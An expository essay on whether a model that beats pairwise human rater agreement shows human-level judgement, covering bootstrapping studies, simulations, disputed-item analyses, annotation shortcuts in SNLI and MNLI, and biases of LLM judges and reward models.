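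For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a regression that predicted that person's ratings from the questionnaire's 11 scales. None of the regressions used the diagnoses, but 25 of the 29 predicted them better than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical formula fitted to one psychologist | 0.31 |
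| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Formula fitted to that average | 0.33 |
| Best formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

The advantage carried over to new patients. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to half of the cases and tested them on the other half, 86% of them still beat their psychologists. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the cases, 72% did.

Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue, illness and distractions lead the same person to rate identical profiles differently, and this random variation can only reduce accuracy. The formula keeps the weight the psychologist usually gives to each scale and leaves out the variation. It also leaves out any real insight that a weighted sum cannot express, such as an informative combination of two scales.

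Goldberg's averages give a rough estimate of both effects. Departing from their own formulas lowered the psychologists' correlation with the diagnoses by just over 0.07, but the insight in those departures raised it by just under 0.05, leaving the formulas ahead by about 0.03.

The result for the average of all 29 psychologists supports this explanation. Averaging had already removed most of the individual noise, and fitting a formula to the average made the predictions slightly worse.

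Goldberg's result is stronger in one way than a win on pairwise human agreement, because the formulas were closer to the diagnoses and not just to other psychologists. But the winning formula was a list of 11 weights. It could not interview a patient or notice an odd questionnaire, and few people would say it exercised clinical judgement. Goldberg also quotes a warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that a formula will copy any misconceptions its judges share.

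Noise removal may not be the whole explanation. Dawes (1972) argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even linear formulas with random weights outperformed real judges in tasks where each cue consistently points in one direction. If so, the formulas succeeded partly because weighted sums suit such tasks, and they depended less on the psychologists' wisdom than Goldberg's account implies.

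Later studies confirmed that the effect is common but usually small. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies in which people judged things such as patients, students, share prices and the weather. A formula fitted to people's judgements was more accurate than the people themselves in 42 of the 52 tasks. It raised the correlation with the outcome by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the range of plausible values for experts included zero. These findings fit Goldberg's explanation if experts are more consistent than novices or notice more that a weighted sum leaves out, but the study did not separate these two possibilities.

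### Human agreement as a supposed ceiling

Despite this history, many researchers who work with language came to believe that no model could exceed pairwise human agreement. In their 2017 paper *Inter-annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of that belief. They quote six papers, some by leading researchers, that state it outright without citing any evidence. A professional literature search service could not find a source either.

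The two researchers then looked for exceptions and found 20 systems, in six papers, that had scored above the agreement between raters. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting lies in courtroom testimony and spotting misplaced stress in German spoken by French learners. The median agreement between raters was 0.75, and the systems' median score was 0.836.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the papers used different measures for people and systems, usually kappa or something like it for the raters and F1 for the system. F1 combines the share of true cases that a system finds with the share of its reported cases that are true. It is about equal to kappa when chance agreement is close to zero, as it often is when raters mark short phrases in a long text, but the two can differ otherwise. Systems are also often tested on adjudicated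 labels where those exist, which is the same mixed comparison that made the models look better earlier. In one of the tasks, however, a few systems also beat the agreement between the raters and the person who settled their disputes. Boguslav and Cohen were searching for exceptions, so the 20 systems do not show how common such wins are.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) removed these complications by simulating the raters in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Each item was a single number, and a higher number made a simulated rater more likely to label the item positive, but chance always played a part. Two raters labelled 500 training items each, and a logistic regression model learned from all 1,000. Both raters and the model then labelled the same 100 new items.

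Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 with each rater was 0.67, while the raters' F1 with one another was 0.58. Kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the raters. The two raters followed the same rule, so they could equally be one person labelling everything twice, in which case the model agreed with that person more than the person agreed with themselves.

In a second set of simulations, one rater was systematically more likely than the other to give the positive label, and this widened the model's lead. Suppose one moderator removes every comment scoring above 40 on a scale of offensiveness, and another removes only those above 60. If a fifth of the comments fall between 40 and 60, spread evenly, the moderators agree on 80% of comments, while a model that draws the line at 50 agrees with each of them on 90%. Both moderators apply their policies without error, and the model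 agrees with each more often because its threshold lies between theirs. A company with good reasons for either policy might not want that compromise.

Richie and colleagues also tested a model that was given only one of the two factors their raters considered. In a setting where the raters differed slightly and reached a respectable kappa of 0.61, the model still agreed with them more than they agreed with one another when the hidden factor mattered a quarter as much to them as the visible one. When the hidden factor mattered half as much, a model that always chose the likelier label still exceeded the raters' agreement in eight of nine settings. It fell short only where the raters followed the same rule with very little noise, so it could gain little from being more consistent than they were.

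The study found that a model can beat pairwise human agreement while ignoring something that every rater takes into account, provided that its greater consistency outweighs what it misses. A win is therefore not enough to show human-level judgement.

A model's consistency explains only part of its advantage over the raters. Richie and colleagues ran each setting again with a model whose choices varied randomly, much as the raters' did. The consistent model had beaten the raters in 26 of 27 settings, and the noisy one still beat them in 20. The noisy model often won because its judgements fell between those of two raters who differed.

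Researchers who believe that human agreement is a ceiling may stop improving a model once it reaches that level. Richie and colleagues suggest that this belief has already led to unnecessary work. Another team built a new test of word similarity partly because models had reached the supposed ceiling on older tests, which might still have been useful.

In both the simulations and the real systems, models tended to score higher on tasks where people agreed more. Low agreement is therefore a reasonable sign that a model will struggle to match individual raters, though it sets no strict limit on how well the model can do.

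### How imitators can beat those they imitate

Many modern models learn by predicting what people would say, so it may seem that they could at best equal their teachers. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives five reasons why they might do better:

- Noise: people's answers vary, and a model that gives the average answer makes smaller errors than the average person.
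- Specialisation: people mostly write about what they know, so a model can learn about water from hydrologists and about insects from entomologists.
- Interpolation: by combining what different people know, a model may answer a question that none of them could answer alone.
- Priors: a model may start from different assumptions and notice a pattern that people have missed, such as a cycle in astronomical records.
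- Tacit knowledge: people can often recognise a good picture or a persuasive text without being able to produce one, and a model that has learned to predict their reactions can search for something they will like.

Cunningham found little evidence in 2023 for the more ambitious of these. Pairwise human agreement would be a poor way to look for such evidence, because a model that detects a pattern all its raters have missed will agree with them less. But removing noise raises a model's agreement with raters, and specialisation may raise it too when most raters can recognise the specialist's answer.

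Chess is a clean test of noise removal because game results show who is better. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict the next move in games from an online chess site. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1,300. Both models played at a rating of around 1,500.

They did so only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable move. The advantage disappeared at a temperature of 1, where the model plays each move about as often as it predicts people would, mistakes included. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model that imitates people this faithfully can never beat the best of the experts it learned from. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays its most probable move, which amounts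 to taking a vote among the players. The two temperatures differ in the same way as the model that copies its raters' slips and the one that always gives the majority label.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weaker players often play sensibly until they make a serious mistake, and a vote removes these mistakes if different players make different ones.

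Voting has limits. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, failed to surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the players' moves were too alike, and they found less variety in that dataset. They also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later separated noise removal from two other ways a model can exceed its sources, skill selection and skill generalisation. These correspond roughly to Cunningham's specialisation and interpolation. Abreu and colleagues studied them with simulated experts who each knew part of a body of facts, and found that varied training data helped models to exceed their sources.

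Cunningham also distinguishes several meanings of "superhuman", which help to interpret a win on pairwise human agreement. In the weakest sense, a model is superhuman if its average error is no larger than the average person's. A more demanding standard compares the model with the average of everyone's answers, and another compares it with the best individual. The strongest requires the model to match the best human answer on every question.

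A win on pairwise human agreement resembles the weakest of these senses, with the group's shared opinion in place of the truth. On some tasks that substitution is almost harmless. Cunningham argues that in text comprehension and content moderation, human answers more or less define what is correct, so a model could be superhuman only in the weaker senses. Even on those tasks, the win alone doesn't show that the model could match the average of a small panel, let alone its best member.

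## What does the comparison show once disputed items are set apart?

The algebra in the last section treated every item as equally hard. Real datasets mix items that all raters label the same way with items they disagree on, and a single agreement score averages over both. A model could score above pairwise human agreement because of the disputed items while making mistakes on items that no rater disputes.

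Elangovan and colleagues looked for this pattern by sorting items according to how far people agreed on them. Their largest datasets were SNLI and MNLI, which contain thousands of sentence pairs. Five people had labelled each pair by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.1 8B) labelled each pair 20 times, and the researchers took each model's most frequent label. They also used 1,600 news summaries that three experts had rated from 1 to 5, and a set of chatbot answers that at least three people had compared in pairs.

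These are the results for Claude 3 Sonnet on one half of MNLI:

| Items | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha between human and model majorities | People matching the majority | Model matching the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 88% | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 100% | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 80% | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 60% | 61% |

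Measured by alpha, the model matches people overall, but it does much worse than they do on unanimous items and much better on the most disputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that disputed items create an illusion. They argue that a model that really approximated the human majority would do so where the majority is beyond doubt.

Some of Llama 3.1 8B's mistakes on such items are clear. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a child jumping into a woman's arms in a pool, and the second describes a mother catching her son. All five people answered that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, since nothing identifies the woman as the child's mother. The model answered that the second follows from the first.

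However, the two alphas also measure different kinds of agreement, one between individual people and the other between two majorities. The percentages compare both people and the model with the human majority. On that measure, people lead overall by 88% to 82%, although they have an advantage because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. On the most disputed items, where alpha gave the model a large lead, people and the model are level.

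The percentages also limit how often the model can have agreed with individual raters. When four of five raters agree on an item, the model matches four of them if it gives the majority label and at most one if it doesn't. Across all items, the model can have agreed with individual raters at most 77% of the time, while the raters agree with one another about 80% of the time. So in a fair comparison, Claude 3 Sonnet did not beat pairwise human agreement on MNLI.

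### The random labeller

To show how much disputed items can make a model look better than it is, Elangovan and colleagues simulated two human raters and a program that labels at random. They point out that where the two people disagree, a third label cannot do worse than the people did, because it matches either one of them, which is an improvement, or neither, which is no worse.

Suppose two moderators disagree about all 100 comments in a set, so their agreement is 0%. A program that labels each comment "abusive" or "not abusive" by coin toss, without reading it, will match one moderator each time and agree with each of them on about half of the comments. It therefore beats pairwise human agreement by about 50 percentage points.

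The coin wins only because somebody picked out the disputed comments. Over a whole dataset, it still agrees with each moderator half the time, so it wins only if the moderators agree with each other on fewer than half of the comments, which is less often than two people tossing coins would agree. The simulation is therefore a good reason to distrust a win on disputed items alone, but it doesn't suggest that a model that wins on a full dataset is guessing. Claude 3 Sonnet was not guessing on the most disputed MNLI pairs, since it matched the majority on 61% of them and a random choice among three labels would have matched on a third.

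### A fresh human on the undisputed items

Selecting unanimous items has the opposite effect and raises human agreement. The human alpha is 1.00 by construction, because these are the items on which all five people agreed. A sixth person would sometimes have disagreed with them, and the model should be compared with that person.

Elangovan and colleagues also compared the models with a single held-out rater, but this rater seems to have been one of the original panel. On summaries that all three experts rated alike for coherence, Mistral's alpha was 0.35 against both the median rating and the held-out rater. The two figures had to match if the held-out rater was one of those three experts, because that rater's score would then equal the median. The comparison is more useful on the most disputed summaries, where Mistral's alpha was 0.55 against the median and 0.36 against the held-out rater,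 while the experts' alpha with one another was 0.19. Using the median therefore accounted for about half of Mistral's lead over the experts, but Mistral still led by 0.17 without it. Over all the summaries, Mistral's alpha was lower than the experts', at 0.42 compared with 0.55.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how a new rater would do, using the leave-one-out method from the ten-item example. The method leaves out each of the five raters in turn and compares that rater with the other four on the items where those four agree. The left-out rater matches the others on every unanimous item. An item with one dissenter counts only in the one round out of five that leaves out the dissenter, and it counts as a mismatch. In MNLI, 58% of items are unanimous and 25% have one dissenter, so the estimate is 58 / (58 + 25/5), or 92%.

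The same calculation works for a third dataset, QAGS, in which three people judged whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources.

| Dataset | Model | Person left out matches the others | Model matches the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Claude 3 Sonnet | 92% | 88% |
| SNLI | Claude 3 Sonnet | 91% | 80% |
| QAGS | Llama 3 70B | 85% | 91% |

On SNLI, the model did worse than a person on items that others found clear. It also did worse on MNLI, but by about 4 points, a much smaller gap than the alphas of 0.83 for the model and 1.00 for people suggest. On QAGS, a new rater would probably have matched the other raters less often than the model did, even though the original analysis gives alphas of 1.00 for people and 0.84 for the model on unanimous items. The model also beats pairwise human agreement on QAGS in a fair comparison, by about 82% to 77%.

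Sorting can also mislead because alpha can drop sharply when nearly every label is the same, as it did for "nation of origin" in the study of NLP papers. People were unanimous on 26 comparisons of two chatbots, and they preferred one of the chatbots in 92% of these. GPT-4 matched them on 22 of the 26, but its alpha was −0.05.

Sorting the items by how much people disagreed exposed a fault in Mistral's coherence ratings that an overall figure would not have revealed. Its alpha with the median human rating was lower on unanimous summaries (0.35) than on the most disputed ones (0.55). People agree most about very good and very bad summaries, and over 24% of the summaries had a median human rating of 5. Mistral almost never gave a 5 and never gave a 1. It still ranked the unanimous summaries about as well as the disputed ones, with rank correlations of 0.62 and 0.57, so it could apparently tell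 good summaries from bad but kept its scores near the middle.

### Newer models on easier and harder tasks

Nakamura and colleagues' replication of 14 political science tasks tests more recent models against individual people. For each task, the three students and the models worked from the same written instructions and the same 100 texts, and the students did not discuss the texts.

On the seven more reliable tasks, the students' alpha of 0.61 fell within the range of the models' scores, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest model. On the other seven, the students' alpha fell to 0.28, while the remaining twelve models scored between 0.29 and 0.44, so all twelve beat pairwise human agreement on the tasks where people agreed least. Selection may account for some of this, because the researchers grouped the tasks by the students' own alpha. Any task on which the students happened to disagree unusually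 often would have landed in the lower group.

Nakamura and colleagues also left out one student at a time. Where the other two agreed, the models matched the third on 89% of texts in the more reliable tasks and 81% in the less reliable ones. The students' agreement rates imply that where two students agreed, a new student would match them about 92% and 81% of the time. The models were slightly behind on the more reliable tasks and level on the less reliable ones, even though their average includes the weak models. They did better than Claude 3 Sonnet did on SNLI, but the tasks are too different to credit newer models with the whole improvement.

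When two of the three students disagreed about a text, the models matched the third student only 66% and 65% of the time. Because there were only two possible labels, the third student was always in the majority on these texts, so the figures show how often the models sided with the majority. The models also disagreed with each other more on these texts. Subject specialists also had trouble with the texts that divided the models, agreeing with one another 60% of the time on those, compared with 93% on texts that the models labelled alike.

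Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers should not assume a model is wrong when it differs from a human label. The evidence supports this, although people and models could find the same text hard for different reasons. They also acknowledge that their students had no training or practice on the tasks, so a trained team would probably have agreed more.

### When people barely agree

The problem is severe when human agreement is close to chance. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, tested software that proposes research questions in astronomy. Raters read the abstracts of later papers and decided whether each question had been answered, partly addressed, raised but left open, or ignored. A non-expert and a professional annotation team independently labelled 90 questions, with a kappa of 0.17.

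The professional team and the non-expert had a kappa of 0.17 with each other. Five LLMs matched or exceeded that with the team, at 0.17 to 0.26, but their kappas with the non-expert ranged from −0.03 to 0.10. Only GPT-4.1 had an average across the two that reached the human figure, at 0.18, and 90 questions are far too few for that difference to be meaningful.

The two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, so comparing only models would have made the labels seem fairly reliable. Mao blames the definitions of the labels, not the judges, and one of his experiments supports this. When GPT-4.1 repeated the task unchanged, its kappa with its own earlier answers was above 0.9. When he replaced the label names with neutral codes but kept the definitions word for word, that kappa fell to 0.57. Some of the model's consistency evidently came from the ordinary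 meaning of words like "answered", which the definitions were supposed to make precise.

Human disagreement also lowers the human baseline when there is an answer key. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested people on tasks normally used to test embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. People averaged 77.6 and the best of 13 models averaged 80.1 across tasks that included sorting, grouping and ranking texts.

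One task was to assign short texts to one of six emotions. A text complaining about having to laugh at customers' dull jokes could express sadness, anger or even surprise. Two raters gave the same label to 52% of the texts. On the rest, at most one of them could match the key, so their average score could not have exceeded 76% whichever of them was right. They actually scored 45.8%, and the best model scored 75.4%. (The 87.1% that the authors quote for the model appears to be its average over four English tasks.)

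On another task, grouping research papers by subject, the two raters' groupings matched each other no better than chance. The raters scored 49.2 against the answer key, while the best model scored 84.6. The key came from the categories under which the papers were filed, but a paper on learning from sound and video could reasonably go under computer vision, machine learning or audio processing. A person who sorts by method will score lower than a model that has learned the filing convention, even though the person has made no mistake.

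El Assadi and colleagues argue that models often look superhuman where people agree least. Low human agreement is a reason to examine a model's win closely, but it does not explain every win in their results. When the task was to rank documents by relevance to a search, people agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.85, yet the best embedding model scored 96.4 in English against 87.2 for people. The best general-purpose LLM scored 78.0 on the ranking tasks, below the human score of 88.3. Most tasks had between 20 and 50 items and no more than two raters, so the individual gaps are uncertain.

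### What the disagreement means

The significance of a win on disputed items depends on why people disagreed about them. People may have made mistakes, read unclear instructions differently, or held different views.

Slips are the simplest case. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes families queuing for a ride at an amusement park, and the second describes people queuing at a restaurant. Three people called this a contradiction, but two answered that the second sentence follows from the first, presumably because they misread it or pressed the wrong button. They would probably correct themselves if they labelled the pair again. On items like this, a model that predicts the majority gives better labels than a typical rater.

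Unclear instructions produce disagreement that can remain after a second reading. In one of the political science tasks, finding emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches, the students' alpha was −0.02. Some of the texts they disagreed on thanked and praised a colleague, and it was unclear whether ordinary parliamentary courtesy should count. Readers and models both have to choose an interpretation, and a model that agrees with most readers has chosen the more popular one, which may not be the one the researchers intended.

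Better instructions can change whether a model beats people. For a task about foreign-policy documents, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and added rules for mixed cases. The students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64, although two of the smallest did worse than before. A model with an alpha of 0.40 under both sets of instructions would have comfortably beaten the students under the old set but fallen well short of them under the new one.

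People still hold different views even when they have all read carefully and understood the question. Elangovan and colleagues include a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each judged for safety by at least 100 people. The raters were not unanimous on any of them, and on 29% of the conversations, fewer than 60% of the raters chose the most popular answer.

Suppose 60 of 100 people consider a chatbot's reply safe and 40 consider it unsafe. By the algebra in the last section, two people picked at random will agree 52% of the time, while a model that always answers "safe" will agree with a random person 60% of the time. Over 1,000 replies that divide people in the same way, that model would call none of them unsafe, although 40% of the human judgements were "unsafe". A model that answered "unsafe" at random 40% of the time would agree with people only 52% of the time, the same as they agree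 with each other.

Discarding minority answers brings the labels closer to what people think when those answers are slips, but on disputed items they are real opinions. If the same people are outvoted each time, perhaps because they have a stricter idea of safety, the model's labels won't reflect their standard. The model's high score measures how well it predicts the majority answer, so an organisation that wanted to know how its users would react could be badly misled. The majority answer is still useful if the organisation needs a single decision and has agreed to settle it by vote.

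(On the real safety dataset, Llama 3 70B failed even to predict the winning side. It matched the most popular answer on 39% of the conversations, compared with 69% for the average rater, so disputed items do not guarantee a model a good score.)

Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure that takes minority answers into account. It groups items by their typical human rating and compares the full spread of human ratings in each group with the spread of the model's ratings, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two spreads are identical. They illustrate the advantage with an item that people rated 2, 3 and 3. A model that rates it 2 and a model that rates it 4 are equally far from the median, but nobody chose 4. In their small example, alpha is the same for both models, while the divergence is lower for the model that gave a rating somebody had chosen. Because the measure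 pools many items, it can hide a serious mistake on a single item, so they recommend also reporting agreement on the items where people are most certain.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that anyone who needs a total rather than a label for each item take a simpler precaution and count the texts that could reasonably go either way first as all negative and then as all positive. If 30 texts out of 100 clearly contain a threat, 50 clearly do not and 20 are open to interpretation, then between 30% and 50% contain one.

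## Could the model be relying on cues other than the quality being judged?

A model can predict its raters' labels without judging what the task asks about if something easier to detect tends to accompany each label. On the gaming forum, the usernames of frequent offenders could be such a cue. The cue may be a shortcut that the dataset's builders accidentally left in the items, or a feature that also sways the raters, such as length or a confident tone. Or the model may already have learned from the same raters or from the test items themselves.

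### A shortcut in the items

The best-studied shortcuts are in SNLI and MNLI, the collections of sentence pairs that Elangovan and colleagues sorted by disagreement. To make the pairs, each crowd worker read one sentence, the premise, and wrote three more, called hypotheses: one that had to be true if the premise was, one that might be true, and one that could not be true.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested whether the workers' writing habits revealed the correct labels. They trained a simple classifier, which uses only words and short word sequences, on the hypotheses alone. Judging whether one sentence follows from another requires seeing both, but the classifier still gave the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test items and for 53.9% and 52.3% of the items in MNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most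 common label would have scored about 35%.

The clues came from how workers wrote the sentences. Workers who needed a false sentence often negated something, so "nobody", "no" and "never" pointed to a contradiction. For a sentence that had to be true, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Some may have been imitating the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample answer. For a sentence that might be true, they added an adjective or a reason, which made it longer.

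Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading models that were given both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on those it had got wrong. The researchers concluded that the field had overestimated such models. That seems correct, though 72.7% is far above chance on the second group, so the models must also have been using the premise.

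A shortcut can also involve both sentences. In MNLI, when every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, the hypothesis usually follows from it: 2,158 training pairs fit this rule and only 261 break it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to find out whether models had learned the rule instead of the inference. Half of its 30,000 template-made sentence pairs follow the overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, and half break it. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words.

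BERT, a language model released in 2018, scored 84% on MNLI after training on it. On HANS, it scored 95% to 99% where the rules gave the right answer and 4% to 16% where they gave the wrong one. Random guessing would have scored 50%. People recruited online also found HANS hard, but they scored 75% on pairs where the hypothesis follows and 77% where it doesn't, so the rules can't explain their mistakes. Three linguists averaged 97%.

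The weakness came largely from the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates, BERT's score rose to about 100% on every part of HANS. But BERT may not have learned the general principle. When they withheld some templates from the added data, it scored 0% on passive sentences like the one about the judge.

Two models can score almost the same on an ordinary test even if one relies much more on a shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) compares a standard BERT with one trained to avoid shortcuts. The standard model scored 84.6% on MNLI and the other scored 83.7%. On the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, the standard model scored 9.5% and the other scored 54.3%, though the latter figure varied a lot between training runs. Anyone choosing between them by MNLI score would have slightly preferred the model that relied more on word overlap.

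### A preference shared with the raters

Human raters have biases too. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined whether people overlook factual errors in text that sounds confident. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some responses, the models were given hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. For others, they had no such instruction. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, marked the errors. The researchers then checked 300 responses more carefully themselves.

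| Tone requested | Responses with factual errors, according to the crowd | According to the careful check |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd reported the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the careful check found the most. With about 60 carefully checked responses per tone, the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% means little, but the gap between the crowd and the careful check is much too large to dismiss. The crowd workers were not labelling carelessly, since their chance-corrected agreement on factual errors was a respectable 0.64 in an earlier round of the study.

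A program that answered "no factual errors" to every authoritative response would appear highly accurate if it were validated only against the crowd. It would match the crowd's verdict about 98% of the time, but the careful check about 75% of the time.

The earlier signal-and-noise model shows why collecting more ratings from the same people would not expose the problem. The signal that all the raters share, $S$, can be split into the quality they are supposed to judge, $Q$, and their shared response to a cue such as length, $C$:

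$$X_j = Q + C + E_j$$

Suppose $Q$ and $C$ are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, while each rater's noise has a variance of 3. Two raters then correlate at (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 3) = 0.40. A program that perfectly measures only the cue correlates with each rater at 1/√5, or about 0.45, and so does a program that perfectly measures only quality. Both beat pairwise human agreement by the same margin, so their agreement with the raters does not show which program measures quality.

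The cue doesn't need to have much influence on scores for a program to beat human agreement by following it. If two raters correlate at $r$, a program that follows only the cue will beat their agreement when the cue accounts for more than $r^2$ of the variation in one rater's scores. That threshold is 16% when $r$ is 0.40 and only 4% when $r$ is 0.20, so beating human agreement is less informative when the raters agree less.

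In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues tested 11 LLMs on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets of human ratings with over 70,000 items. In most of the datasets that allowed the comparison, the models agreed with the pooled ratings less than a single rater did. On computer-generated recipes, GPT-4o agreed with them more than a single rater did (0.78 against 0.65). But Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may appear to agree simply because similar biases affect both.

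Some of Bavaresco and colleagues' results suggest that surface features affect the models' judgements. When the task was to score items on a scale, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. This may be because non-experts rely more on surface features, although Bavaresco and colleagues call this explanation speculative. The results on LLMBar, a dataset in which the judge has to pick the answer that follows an instruction, are stronger evidence. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.84 on ordinary pairs but 0.58 on pairs designed to make the wrong answer look more attractive. Gemini 1.5 fell from 0.79 to 0.29.

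### Biases that people do not share

If a cue sways the model but not the raters, it lowers agreement between the model and the raters, which makes the cue easier to detect. Researchers have found several such cues that affect LLM judges, the models that grade or compare outputs in place of people.

The order of the answers can influence an LLM judge's verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, shows them each pair of answers in both orders. When asked about overall quality, the judges chose whichever answer came first in 16.4% of pairs and whichever came second in 5.4%. The size of the effect depends on the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini favoured it on 17, which could easily be chance.

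Length is a more complicated case because people often prefer longer answers too, though Hosking and colleagues found that their raters did so only until the text became repetitive. *PRIMEAPE* therefore measures each judge's preference for length relative to people's. GPT-4o-mini's preference was 11.3 percentage points stronger, but Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.9 points weaker. When people called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

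Formatting has a similar effect. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers and preferred the answer with headings, bullet points and bold type 57% of the time. Four of the five LLM judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than that. The human sample is tiny, and one of the two people was the paper's first author.

Judges may also favour their own writing, but this is harder to establish. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model that prefers its own answer may have written the better one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, addresses this by comparing the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the ranks the same answer gets from other judges.

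*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues that researchers who want a judge to match people should correct it relative to human preferences, since human ratings have biases too. That is sensible for that goal, but the corrected judge keeps whatever bias the raters have. The correction can therefore raise its agreement with them without making it any better at spotting false claims that are stated confidently.

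### The same raters, or the same items

A model can also do well because it has learned the habits of the people who created a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets whose annotators wrote both the items and the answers. For one of these, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote the 5,457 multiple-choice science questions, and one of them wrote 24%.

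Geva and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4% when its input identified each question's writer. BERT could also recognise the most prolific writers from their questions alone. When they tested it on five different groups of five writers whose questions were excluded from its training data, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same number of questions.

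Geva and colleagues tested whether the new writers' questions were just harder. They took prolific writers whose work they had kept out of the training data and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's questions into it. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, which wouldn't happen if difficulty were the only problem. The effect was marginal on MNLI, which has far more items, spread more evenly over 380 writers, so the problem is not universal.

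People who only assign labels leave no prose for a model to recognise, but they may share a strict threshold or a preference for a certain kind of answer. The AI paper reviewer described earlier could have learned such shared habits, because Jiang and Ng fitted its weights to scores from the same conference whose reviewers it then matched. It might not match the reviewers of a conference with other priorities.

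In the extreme case, the model has seen the test items and their labels during training. SNLI and MNLI have been public for years, and the web text used to train LLMs may include them. A model that had memorised the majority labels would agree with individual raters as often as any model can, without judging the items.

Mathematics is a cleaner example because researchers can write new problems of the same difficulty. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison by Hugh Zhang's team, in which models scored higher on public mathematics tests than on unpublished equivalents. The gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate the public problems.

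### Experiments that separate the cue from the quality

To find out what a model relies on, researchers have to separately vary features that normally occur together. On the forum, they could swap the usernames on abusive and harmless comments and see whether the verdicts change. They could also keep the username and rewrite a threat as a friendly remark. If only the rewriting changes the verdicts, the model is responding to what the comments say and not to the usernames, which agreement figures can't show.

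Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each cue, they took answers to 100 questions and had an LLM rewrite each answer to exaggerate the cue. Because rewriting can change an answer in other ways, they had the LLM reverse the exaggeration in a second rewrite, then paired the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, as did three LLM judges and four reward models, which score answers during the training of chatbots.

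On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The LLM judges chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models preferred lists 89.5% of the time but disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people mostly preferred lists too. An agreement score would therefore have revealed the bias toward flattery but not the one toward lists.

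The reward models' reliance on such cues probably comes from their training data. In that data, when only one of two answers contained a list, people chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. Training the models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was labelled as worse reduced their disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

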